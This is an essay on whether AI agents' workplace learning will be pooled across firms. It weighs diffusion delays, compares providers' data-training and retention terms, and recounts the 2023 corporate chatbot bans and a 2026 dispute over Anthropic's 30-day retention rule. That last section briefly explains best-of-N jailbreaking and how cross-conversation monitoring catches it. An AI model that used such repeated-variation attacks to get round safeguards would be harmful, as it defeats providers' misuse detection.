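Microsoft offers a partial answer in Frontier Tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to fit a model to a customer's own workflows. The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026) reports Microsoft's claims that a model tuned for Excel matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 while running up to ten times more efficiently, and that a model customized for the consulting firm McKinsey beat every other system tested at about a tenth of the cost. These are the seller's own figures. They show that tuning can make a model cheaper for particular tasks, but Feldstein's doubt is about a model that keeps absorbing what employees know.

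PPC Land points out that Nadella's July essay doesn't explain how a company without engineers would build a private learning environment. Two small wholesalers of building materials would probably have to buy theirs ready-made, and how private it was would depend on the seller's terms.

Feldstein also objects that all the gains in Nadella's scheme go to the firm. Under the scheme, he argues, workers are valuable only while they produce new ideas for the AI to absorb. Cheaper staff can then carry out those ideas with the AI's guidance. He proposes that firms record who contributed each skill and let workers take that record to their next employer.

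If Firm A ignores this advice, its accountants have a reason to correct the agent less often, since each correction makes them easier to replace. An accountant could also move to Firm B and teach its agent about rebates in her first week, even if both firms have refused all pooling.

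## The case that organizations absorb upgrades slowly

Patel and Nadella disagree about who will own what agents learn at work. Some researchers think ownership matters less than it seems, because most organizations would need years to make good use of a learning upgrade even if they all agreed to pool what their agents learn.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because it has to pass through several stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision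 to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. The law journal Jotwell gives an example from legal work, in which a new language model is an invention, a better research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion comes when many law firms start to use that tool.

A learning algorithm would likewise be an invention, and an accounting agent that uses it would be an innovation. Firm A would adopt the agent by letting it post entries to the ledger. In a note quoted in Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities says that AI systems may speed up their own improvement, but that this doesn't mean firms will adopt them at a compounding rate.

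### What the historical delays measure

Narayanan and Kapoor take their longest example of delay from the economic historian Paul David's work on electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant changing how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

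This delay was more in benefiting from electricity than in getting it. Similarly, Firm A could receive a learning agent in March and spend two years using it only to double-check entries an accountant had typed. That use would count toward a fleet-wide upgrade, but the firm's productivity would hardly change.

AI adoption figures also depend on what is measured. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this came to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. Averaged over all workers, that is 12 to 84 minutes in a 40-hour week.

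Delays are longer still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems use decades-old statistical techniques. The hospital software company Epic tried a more complex tool for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. An agent that learns from a firm's records could similarly rely on an accountant's holds to identify problem invoices, and it would look very accurate until the accountant stopped checking them.

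Much of what an organization knows is tacit, and a model can't absorb it by reading. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that products will have to be tried and improved separately in each sector and, for complex tasks, perhaps in each organization, which would limit "rapid, parallel learning". Reluctance to share sensitive data could limit it further. Like Nadella, they therefore expect much of the learning to happen firm by firm, but their main reason is that the knowledge is hard to extract. That reason is weaker for lessons that apply elsewhere, such as Firm A's on rebates, because once one firm has extracted them and the provider has pooled them, other firms can use them too.

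### Which delays remain when software is hosted

Business software is a closer precedent than electricity, because firms also put off new versions of programs they already own. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel repeated his complaint that people blame diffusion for what the models can't do. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that diffusion was "very real" and listed causes that are familiar from software upgrades at large firms.

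Suppose Firm A runs an accounting program on its own server and the maker releases a new version. The program reads stock levels from the warehouse and sends payment files to the bank, so the firm must test both connections. Amodei's examples were changing security permissions and rewriting an old program that checks code before release. A hosted model, which runs on the provider's machines and reaches customers through an API, needs similar tests. If the new version formats a date differently, the program that reads its answers may fail.

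Staff also need retraining. They can instruct a language model in ordinary English, without learning new menus as they might for an installed program, but they still have to learn which jobs they can hand over and where the model tends to go wrong. An agent that keeps learning would make this harder, because its weaknesses may change from month to month.

Certification delays both kinds of software. Amodei said that a new AI product at a large company has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and that a company selling food would adopt it many months after a young start-up. Hosting can shorten later reviews if the customer approved the service once and allowed the provider to update it, but it saves little time if every version needs approval.

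A change freeze is a period when a firm forbids changes to important systems, for example while it closes the year's books. If Firm A owns the program, it can wait until February to upgrade. If it uses a hosted model, it depends on the provider to keep the old version available. With a learning agent, the firm would also have to switch off learning during the freeze, so the agent would not learn from the year-end close, which includes some of the hardest entries it would see.

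Contract cycles delay hosted upgrades less than installed ones. A firm may have to buy each new installed version and may wait for the next budget to do so, but a subscription can include new versions. The first purchase is still slow. Amodei described company leaders who must justify spending $50 million on Claude Code, explain it to people two levels below them, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers.

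In his November 2025 interview with Patel, Nadella recalled that customers used to spend large sums on storage machines to run SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Moving to the cloud ended that expense and let firms in India, where Microsoft had sold few servers, rent a fraction of one. But Nadella expects AI's economic benefits to take time, because "the work, the work artifact, and the workflow" all have to change. He said the Industrial Revolution took 70 years or more to produce visible growth and that AI might take 20 or 25.

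Hosting therefore removes most of the delay in receiving a new version but much less of the delay in reorganizing work around it. Patel objects that even this second delay should be short, because firms hire people all the time and an AI would be easier to bring in. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm could hire copies of a model it had already vetted. The comparison is fair for an agent that can do a whole job. But firms don't yet have a good idea of what agents do well and badly, and can't yet hold them responsible for mistakes, as a manager can with an accountant.

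### When users don't have to choose

Upgrades can spread slowly when users have to choose them. ChatGPT users at first had to select OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after the models' release, fewer than 1% of users did so on any given day, Narayanan and Kapoor report in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Use of the thinking models rose dramatically after GPT-5 began switching between models automatically.

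Narayanan and Kapoor cite the low figure as evidence that "deployment is not diffusion". But the rise that followed suggests that people can start using an upgrade's new ability without changing their habits once the provider makes the choice for them. This case involves a consumer product, and the newsletter gives no figure for use after the change. Businesses with their own applications have more control over which model they get. Still, a provider that wanted a learning upgrade to spread quickly would have good reason to switch learning on by default.

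Default learning would not give every customer a capable agent, because an agent learns only from the work it gets. If Firm A uses its agent only to draft reminders to late payers, the agent won't learn to handle rebates until somebody gives it the ledger and corrects its entries. Slow adoption can therefore hold back learning at a firm long after the algorithm has reached everyone.

### How fast growth changes the arithmetic

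Amodei describes adoption as "fast, but not infinitely fast". Anthropic's revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025, and he said it added another few billion in January 2026. But he told Patel that large companies were many months behind start-ups, although they were adopting Claude Code much faster than they usually adopt new technology.

Growth that fast can speed up a fleet-wide upgrade in a way the older precedents don't capture, because new customers have no old version to test against and can start on the newest one. If a provider's use grows tenfold in a year at a steady rate, it multiplies by the fourth root of ten in three months, so 100 units of work become about 178. If all 78 new units run on the upgraded model, only 11 of the original 100 have to move for the upgrade to reach half the total.

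| Growth in use per year | Share of work after three months that is new | Share of the original work that must move to reach half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Threefold | 24% | 34% |
| Fivefold | 33% | 25% |
| Tenfold | 44% | 11% |

These figures are optimistic about how far an upgrade would spread. Revenue is an imperfect measure of work done, because prices change and a customer may pay more for the same job. Some growth also comes from existing applications that stay on an old version as they expand. Amodei also expected Anthropic's growth to slow somewhat in 2026. But even at threefold growth, two thirds of the original work could stay on its old version for three months without preventing a fleet-wide upgrade. The slowest organizations have little effect on whether one occurs, though they may greatly affect how much of the economy it reaches.

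Amodei limits Anthropic's spending on computing because he thinks customers may take years to absorb a breakthrough. Fortune (2026) reports that, in his view, a slight miscalculation could ruin the company, which was spending more cautiously than the largest cloud companies. He told Patel he had a hunch that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away. Trillions of dollars in revenue might follow a year or two later, and he could imagine a delay of five years, though he doubted it would take that long. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing and earned $800 billion, it would go bankrupt.

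### Whether cautious firms set the pace

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Scott Alexander and his colleagues argue that the most aggressive users determine the speed of adoption, while Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative ones. Hospitals were slow to buy sepsis predictors because a purchase required meetings, contracts and training, but individual doctors simply opened ChatGPT. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

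Surveys of doctors differ widely, however. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the American Medical Association's finding that about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. A majority used AI for something, but that included transcribing dictated notes. The 76% figure shows that many doctors will use AI without waiting for their hospital's approval, but it is weak evidence of how much of their work they would give to an agent.

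Alexander and his colleagues also point to the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. Its owner briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. A provider that releases a learning upgrade too early may lose fewer customers than the cautious view suggests, at least among free users.

Pooling experience across firms makes the argument about aggressive users much stronger, because a bold firm's experience then improves the model its cautious rival will eventually receive. The cautious firm can take three years to trust its agent without slowing the shared model's improvement, if enough other firms do similar work and share their experience.

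Checking the agent's work may then become the main obstacle. Willison (2026) discusses an analysis that found three bottlenecks in software development: deciding what to build, verifying and being accountable for the result, and the deep human understanding that both require. Willison finds that AI helps him decide and verify, but that his value still depends mainly on his own understanding.

Amodei is less convinced that familiarity with a particular workplace holds coding agents back. Patel suggested that programming is unusual because the code contains much of what a newcomer needs to know. Amodei replied that reading the code would then replace learning on the job, since a programmer might need six months to understand code that a model can take into its context window. Patel's point matters for Firm A, whose accountants keep much of their knowledge in their heads. A learning agent could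 pick some of it up, but someone would still have to check that the agent had learned the right thing.

Narayanan and Kapoor also helped write a paper on AI agents that, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has improved more slowly. If an agent gets 99 of 100 invoices right but no one can predict which one it will get wrong, a person may have to check all 100. A learning upgrade that raised average accuracy without making failures easier to predict would save the firm little checking.

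### What happens if AI learns as well as people do

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, after finding more agreement than they expected. They agreed that AI would spread gradually until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, generalize, work independently and coordinate at least as well as top humans. They also agreed that if companies developed and deployed such systems within the next decade, the systems would not be a normal technology. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their framework would then have failed or stopped being useful.

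This concession limits what their argument can prove about a learning upgrade. The argument gives good reasons to expect firms to be slow to absorb an agent that learns a little and needs supervision. Its reasons are much weaker for an agent that learns any office job as quickly as a capable new employee, because that agent could do part of the adapting that firms now have to do themselves. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the critic oliviahelens makes the related objection that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this wouldn't show AI will keep following the path of earlier technologies.

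Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone could build strong AGI in a laboratory and then release it. They expect that the system would need to interact with the real world for a long time, which would limit the speed of progress. Their main example is the self-driving car. Better technology let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which in turn improved the technology. This process took more than two decades because each round had to be safe enough to justify the next.

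The AI Futures Project responds that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some of them passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because their software needed far more examples than a person does, so better learning would shorten every round. This is a strong reply to the idea that experience must always accumulate slowly. It is less persuasive about release, because a bad habit in a shared model would reach every car that runs it and endanger many more people than one teenage driver could.

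## What provider contracts allow for each kind of customer

How fast a shared model gains experience depends partly on whose work the provider may train it on. Under AI companies' terms, this depends mainly on the type of account. Providers can usually train on data from free and personal plans unless the user objects, but they can train on data from business plans or API access only if the firm agrees. If a bookkeeper at Firm A pastes the ledger into her personal account and the finance director uploads it to the firm's business account, different rules apply to the same figures.

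Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which covers business customers, states that "Anthropic may not train models on Customer Content from Services." Customer content means what the customer submits and what the model returns. OpenAI makes a similar promise by default for its business products and API. GitHub, the code-hosting company that Microsoft owns, does the same for firms that buy the business versions of its coding assistant, Copilot. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets different rules for individuals.

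The table also draws on *Claude privacy* (2026), a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT by the privacy company Anonyome Labs. The other sources are Anthropic's help pages about retention, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* for businesses.

| Account | Training of shared models | Customer's choice | How long the company keeps data | Terms as of |
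|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | On by default | Can opt out | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | March 2026, according to Anonyome Labs |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | Off by default | No action needed | Qualifying organizations set the period | Undated |
| OpenAI API | Off by default | Can opt in | Qualifying organizations can choose zero retention | Undated |
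| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Depends on the user | Must choose, can change later | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days | July 2026 |
| Claude for Work | Off by default | Can opt in | Until the customer deletes a chat, then up to 30 days | Undated |
| Anthropic API | Off by default | Can opt in | Up to 30 days; zero retention by agreement for most models | Undated; exception to zero retention from June 2026 |
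| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | On by default | Can opt out | No period in the announcement | April 2026 |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | Off | No action needed | Depends on the customer's Data Protection Agreement | April 2026 |

Users of the consumer chatbots Google Gemini and Microsoft's general chatbot, also named Copilot, can also switch off the settings that allow training, according to Which?'s *How to stop AI chatbots from using your data*. ABC News' *One Tech Tip* reported in August 2024 that Google kept adults' Gemini chats for 18 months by default, though this may have changed. Meta gave people less control over their Facebook and Instagram posts. In 2025 it let Europeans refuse training on those posts, as EU law required, but didn't give Americans that choice, according to *How to stop your images and data from being used*, by the campaign group TCAI.

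### Training on data, keeping it and reading it

A provider that promises not to train on a firm's data may still store it and let some employees read it. OpenAI offers eligible API customers zero data retention (ZDR), under which it doesn't keep prompts or outputs after processing them. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI also promises that its staff can't review the content and that it won't train on it unless the customer opts in. The one exception to deletion is images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which it keeps for manual review.

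Anthropic's ordinary API customers get the promise on training but a weaker one on retention. Anthropic normally deletes their inputs and outputs within 30 days, but if its safety systems flag a conversation for breaching its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

A provider can also store data without being able to read it. OpenAI is developing an option to store a customer's content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Automated systems would check the content for misuse and report only the type and severity of any risk to OpenAI's staff.

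If the provider stores Firm A's 4% rebate for 30 days but never trains on it, a hacker or a safety reviewer might see the figure, but Firm B's agent won't learn it from the shared model. If the provider trained on Firm A's ledger and then deleted it, the figure could end up in the weights without any employee reading it. The promise not to train therefore matters most for preventing pooling.

When learning is fast, a deletion deadline is a poor substitute for that promise. A provider that matched Cursor's five-hour training cycle could complete 144 cycles in 30 days. The deadline matters more for work with slow feedback. If an auditor finds in January that the agent booked a rebate wrongly in June, the provider can learn from the mistake only if someone still has the June session. A customer that allowed training but insisted on quick deletion would contribute little about such mistakes.

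### Anthropic's consumer terms in 2025

In an earlier version of its *Privacy Policy*, Anthropic promised not to train on users' inputs or outputs unless its safety systems flagged the conversation, a user reported the material, or the user opted in.

On August 28, 2025, Anthropic asked everyone on its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, including Claude Code sessions under those plans (*Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, 2025). The request did not cover business, government or education plans, or the API, including access through Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic first set September 28 as the effective date, then moved it to October 8 (*Updates to our Privacy Policy*). After that date, existing users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

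If users agree to let Anthropic train on their sessions, it can keep new and resumed sessions for up to five years. For everyone else, the limit remained 30 days, which the help page says start when a user deletes a chat. Anthropic removes the link to the user's identity before it uses the sessions for training, and tries to filter out sensitive data.

Anonyome Labs calls this opt-in because users have to decide, but Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) treats it as a move to opt-out. The contract supports Open Terms Archive, since the clause that ConductAtlas quotes allows training "unless you opt out of training through your account settings". But the app made people choose, so few could have agreed simply by ignoring the change. Users who refuse still contribute to training when they send feedback or when a safety system flags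 their chat.

The permission can cover the whole conversation and data from Claude's Chrome extension, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* It excludes incognito chats and the raw content of connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copies that content into the chat. An accountant who connects her files may therefore expose less data to training than one who pastes in the ledger.

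Users can withdraw permission, but only for future training runs. Anthropic won't remove their sessions from training runs already in progress or from models it has already trained. If a provider updated its model every day, one day's permission could be enough for a lesson to enter the shared weights permanently.

In return for this access, Anthropic promised "better models for all users" rather than payment. This is a direct offer of pooling, and business customers also benefit when they use later Claude models. The October 2025 terms still appear to be in force. The company's next substantial privacy update, effective July 8, 2026, added details about connected apps and identity checks but still let users decide whether their data is used for training.

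### GitHub's Copilot terms in 2026

GitHub used to state clearly that it would not train on data from any Copilot plan, according to *I checked the settings* (2026), a post by the Japanese IT company Classmethod. On March 25, 2026, GitHub announced that from April 24 it would train on interaction data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ unless the user opted out. Users who had already refused to let GitHub collect this data for product improvement did not have to opt out again.

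The data includes more than the questions people type. GitHub lists suggestions that users accept or change, the code around the cursor, comments, file names, the structure of the project and the way a user moves through it. A model could learn from these records how an experienced programmer works, which finished code alone does not show.

GitHub had tested the idea on Microsoft employees during the previous year. It reported "meaningful improvements", including higher acceptance rates for suggestions in several programming languages, but gave no figures. It concluded that data from a wider group would help with a wider range of work. This is some evidence that pooling data helps, though GitHub had an interest in finding it. Acceptance rates also measure only how many suggestions programmers kept, not whether the code was better.

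Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise, and student and teacher accounts are exempt from GitHub's AI model training, according to ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy*. GitHub also excludes interactions in enterprise-owned repositories, where firms keep their code. It doesn't train on code stored in other private repositories, but if an individual uses Copilot there, GitHub may train on the code that Copilot processes.

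This leaves organizations responsible for checking which accounts their staff use. Washington State University, for example, approves Copilot for its code only through licenses it manages. Its *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) bans personal plans for that work unless the user has disabled training and obtained written approval. A small wholesaler without an IT department might never notice that its only programmer was using a personal plan.

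GitHub may share the data with Microsoft and its other affiliates for AI development. It promises that users' refusals and enterprise protections will still apply to shared data, and that it won't give the data to outside AI companies to train their own models. Contractors may help GitHub with training, but only for GitHub's purposes. Individuals who refuse to share their data keep all of Copilot's features, so GitHub has not adopted Patel's suggestion of withholding the best product from them.

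### How business data can still reach training

Feedback buttons are the simplest way for business customers' data to enter training. According to Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training?*, the company may train on material that business customers report through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it keeps data from those reports for five years.

Suppose Firm A's agent books a rebate in the wrong month. If an accountant types the correction into the conversation, it counts as customer content and Anthropic can't train on it, but Anthropic may be able to train on the same correction if she presses thumbs-down and explains the mistake there. The commercial terms leave feedback to the customer's "sole discretion", but in practice the employee using the agent may make the decision. Corrections are the know-how that Nadella most fears firms will leak, so a firm that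 wants to rule out all training on its data has to stop its staff from submitting feedback.

A firm can also agree to share all the data it submits. Under the Development Partner Program in Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, a customer can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic use this data, including for training. OpenAI offers a similar choice in its API control panel. Anthropic's commercial terms also allow amendments that both sides sign, so a large customer could try to negotiate a price for its data.

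Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) already requires customers with ZDR to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days if they want to use its most capable models, or "covered models". The company wants the data for safety checks, and the ban on training still applies. But a provider could make permission to train on customer data a condition of access in the same way, as Patel expects.

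Information about how a customer uses a model is harder to classify than the ledgers. In its terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud, Anthropic (2024) separated "usage data," such as the volume of use, from customer content. If the contract permits, Anthropic may also anonymize an organization's data for research or statistics and keep it longer.

For instance, a count of failed tasks might show that agents struggle with freight invoices. The provider could then invent thousands of invoices and train on those, which would give every customer some of the benefit of pooling without using anyone's documents. The invented invoices would miss unusual cases that nobody at the provider thought of. Anthropic's confidentiality clause may limit even this use of failure counts, because it covers anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential and allows that information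 to be used only to carry out the contract.

### Whether "train" covers a customer's own copy

A weight fork is a copy of a model whose weights have been changed for only one customer. Adjusting a fork with Firm A's ledgers is training in the ordinary sense of the word, even if no other customer ever uses the fork. Anthropic's ban would therefore cover updates to a fork unless another clause allowed them.

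The Anthropic service terms contain such a clause for fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model, and "other forms of model customization". A customer's use of these services doesn't violate "the prohibition on training in the Agreement" as long as the training is solely for that customer's use of the services.

The exception is slightly ambiguous because it could lift either of two restrictions in the agreement. One bars Anthropic from training on customer content, and the other bars customers from using Claude to train competing models. But the same clause classifies the customer's training materials as customer content and describes using them to produce a tuned model. The service terms also override the general terms if the two conflict. Anthropic could therefore update Firm A's fork at the firm's request under either reading.

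Anthropic would have a weaker contractual case for switching on weight learning for every API customer by default, because the exception covers a customer's use of a tuning service, not a provider's decision to train. It would probably need customers to accept the service or new terms first. Learning through notes avoids this difficulty because the weights don't change.

Merging the forks into one model would go further. A provider could argue that it was combining weights, which are neither inputs nor outputs, and so was not training on customer content. That argument looks weak under Anthropic's terms, because Firm A's fork would no longer be solely for Firm A, and the firm could also object under the confidentiality clause. But the terms don't mention merging, so a firm that wanted certainty could ask for a sentence that bans the provider from using, for other customers, any weights, updates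 or notes derived from the firm's data.

OpenAI's promise covers "training or improving our models". "Improving" is broader than "training" and seems to include merging customers' updates into a shared model. The phrase "our models" arguably leaves out a custom model reserved for one customer.

The restriction on customers also complicates Nadella's advice. Suppose Firm A saves Claude's corrected ledger entries and uses them to train an open model to replace Claude. Under the commercial terms, the firm owns Claude's outputs, but Anthropic could argue that the firm used them to train a competing model. A firm that wants to be free to switch should settle whether the terms allow this training before it builds its private learning system on Claude's answers.

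### How quickly the terms could change

Changes to Anthropic's standard commercial terms take effect 30 days after it posts them. If it posted terms on March 1 that allowed training on customer data, it could begin on March 31, but only with data from that date onward, because changes don't apply retroactively. The two changes for individuals were about as quick. GitHub's started 30 days after it was announced, and Anthropic's deadline came 41 days after its announcement. A provider could therefore change its standard terms well within the three months that count as sudden here, although large firms may have negotiated contracts that it can't change alone.

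Anthropic has already changed its service terms for business customers in other ways. An earlier version ended with the Development Partner Program. The current version adds the covered-models clause, which overrides any promise of zero retention.

If a provider broke its promise instead of changing it, a small customer might recover little. Anthropic limits most damages to the previous 12 months' fees and excludes lost profits. If Firm A paid $1,000 a month, the limit would be $12,000, less than a quarter of the $50,000 a year it lost in the earlier example of a leak to its rival. The firm could still ask for an order to stop the misuse, but it would first have to discover the misuse.

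The risk of losing customers probably deters providers more than the risk of paying damages. Firm A can end its contract with Anthropic at any time by giving notice, and HubSpot withdrew its new data terms within days when customers objected. Anthropic and GitHub both exempted business accounts when they began training on individuals' data, which suggests that they expected firms to object more strongly or thought business data was less worth the trouble. A provider could decide that new terms were worthwhile if it came to value business data more or if its customers found it harder to leave.

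In most cases, the barrier is a contract default that a provider can renegotiate. Firms can make it harder to remove by keeping their data out of the provider's reach. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, the software doesn't give Anthropic access to their inputs or outputs, apart from an exception in Anthropic's terms for covered models. OpenAI's plan for encryption keys that only customers hold would have a similar effect. To train on these customers' data, a provider would need someone to give it the data as well as a new clause permitting the training.

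## How long corporate refusals last, from the 2023 chatbot bans to the 2026 retention dispute

A firm that dislikes a provider's data terms can refuse the product, but it gives up more by refusing if the product is much better than the alternatives. Large companies faced that choice in 2023, when many kept their staff off ChatGPT. They faced it again in 2026, when Anthropic began storing business customers' prompts for 30 days as a condition of using its most capable models.

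### The bans of 2023

In March 2023 Samsung let engineers in its semiconductor division use ChatGPT. Within about three weeks, according to Korean press reports, three employees had given it confidential material. Two pasted in source code they wanted to fix or improve, and the third submitted a record of a meeting to have it turned into minutes. In May Samsung banned generative AI tools from company devices and internal networks. In a memo reported by Bloomberg, Samsung warned staff that data on outside servers was hard to retrieve or delete and might reach other users.

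Firm A would have the same fear about its 4% rebate. The risk depended on which product the staff used. OpenAI's promise not to train on API data by default took effect only on March 1, 2023, and it didn't cover people using the ordinary chatbot.

JPMorgan Chase had already restricted ChatGPT in February, without any known leak. In May Apple restricted it for some employees, along with GitHub's Copilot.

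JPMorgan's refusal lasted about a year and a half. By August 2024 the bank had given more than 60,000 employees an assistant called LLM Suite, which ran on an OpenAI model. Teresa Heitsenrether, the bank's chief data and analytics officer, told CNBC that JPMorgan didn't want its data used to train the model, because that data distinguished the bank from its competitors. JPMorgan could drop its ban while still objecting to training because OpenAI was by then selling access on terms that excluded training on customer data.

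The other two cases are less clear. Samsung announced its own model, Gauss, in November 2023, but few firms could afford to build one. Apple said in June 2024 that Siri would pass some questions to ChatGPT and that OpenAI would not store them. That feature is for Apple's customers, so it is weak evidence of what Apple's engineers may use.

Many employees used AI at work without waiting for their employer's approval. In a Salesforce survey of more than 14,000 workers in 14 countries, published in November 2023, 28% used generative AI at work, and more than half of those did so without formal approval. Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries in early 2024 and found that 78% of those who used AI at work brought their own tools. All three companies sell AI products. Many employers also had no rule on AI, so using a tool without approval did not necessarily mean breaking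 a ban.

Still, the surveys suggest that a ban can backfire. If Firm A bans chatbots and its bookkeeper uses her personal account anyway, that account's looser training terms apply, and more of the firm's data may reach a shared model than if the firm had bought a business plan.

### Anthropic's retention rule

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Both models required 30-day data storage, which was a change only for businesses with zero data retention (ZDR). Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned these businesses that the rule overrode their negotiated ZDR agreements and that they couldn't opt out.

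The rule was meant to catch attacks that no single request reveals. Anthropic gave the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one works. A safety system that checks each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern. Stolen passwords and access keys are similarly hard to detect because a thief's requests can look ordinary one at a time. By default, no Anthropic employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open those that the automated systems flagged, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access.

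Many regulated firms accepted this reasoning and still couldn't use the models, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. If Anthropic held their data, they would have to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storing sensitive material. Many must also follow rules on who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports. The firms objected less to human review of flagged conversations than to Anthropic's staff doing it. Help Net Security also notes that Anthropic never argued that detection required exactly 30 days.

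Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers and compliance staff reviewed the terms, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. This is weak evidence of how much a typical firm would give up, because Microsoft told its staff to use its own alternatives and was already canceling their Claude Code licenses and moving them to a GitHub product.

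Firms that refused to use the model directly didn't always keep their data away from it. Forrester noted that any software supplier could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. If Firm A's accounting software supplier did this, the firm's protection would depend on its contract with that supplier.

In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would endanger its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". But it called retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks.

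It is hard to tell how much business Anthropic lost because of the rule. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* cited reports in August that OpenAI had grown more slowly than Anthropic in the second quarter, and that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion. But the rule was in force for only the last three weeks of that quarter. Firms could also refuse Fable and remain customers, since they could keep ZDR on Anthropic's other models.

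### How the rule softened

On August 19 OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse across several conversations without giving up ZDR. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described a user who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Either question might be innocent, but together they may indicate an attack. ZDR customers' conversations stay on infrastructure they control, and OpenAI receives only a limited signal about any risk. OpenAI said customers can choose to share the content if they want to dispute the result.

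The next day CNA carried a Reuters report that Anthropic would let business customers keep the required 30 days of data in their own cloud accounts. Reuters' unnamed source said the change had been in development for months and involved more than 100 customers, which suggests that it did not begin as a response to OpenAI, despite the timing. The rule had taken effect only 72 days earlier, so if the source is right, Anthropic began looking for a compromise soon after that, or perhaps even before.

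Competition may have mattered anyway. OpenAI presented its system as a way to keep offering zero data retention (ZDR), so customers could already threaten to move their work to OpenAI. Anthropic's warning about competitors shows it had considered this risk.

Anthropic announced the compromise on September 1 under the name Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). A customer can store the data in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Automated systems look for misuse and send alerts to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

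Anthropic talked with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Eight members of a financial-sector security group helped define who would hold the data and the keys, what the automated systems could see, and when a person could look at the data. Help Net Security notes that these were large buyers that chose to take part. Their wishes may therefore differ from those of most customers.

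The interim arrangement shows customers' bargaining power more clearly than EFS does. Only weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic waived it for some of its most important customers, letting those eligible use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR until EFS was ready. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the waiver to customers' internal business applications, with separate terms for some products built on Claude, and allows the company to withdraw it.

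Data retention was one of several complaints Anthropic was trying to settle. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* also lists price and safeguards, and estimates that the new model would cost 25% less than Fable 5 for typical work. Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and most of its revenue came from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. The planned share sale gave Anthropic unusual reasons to avoid a quarrel with the largest banks.

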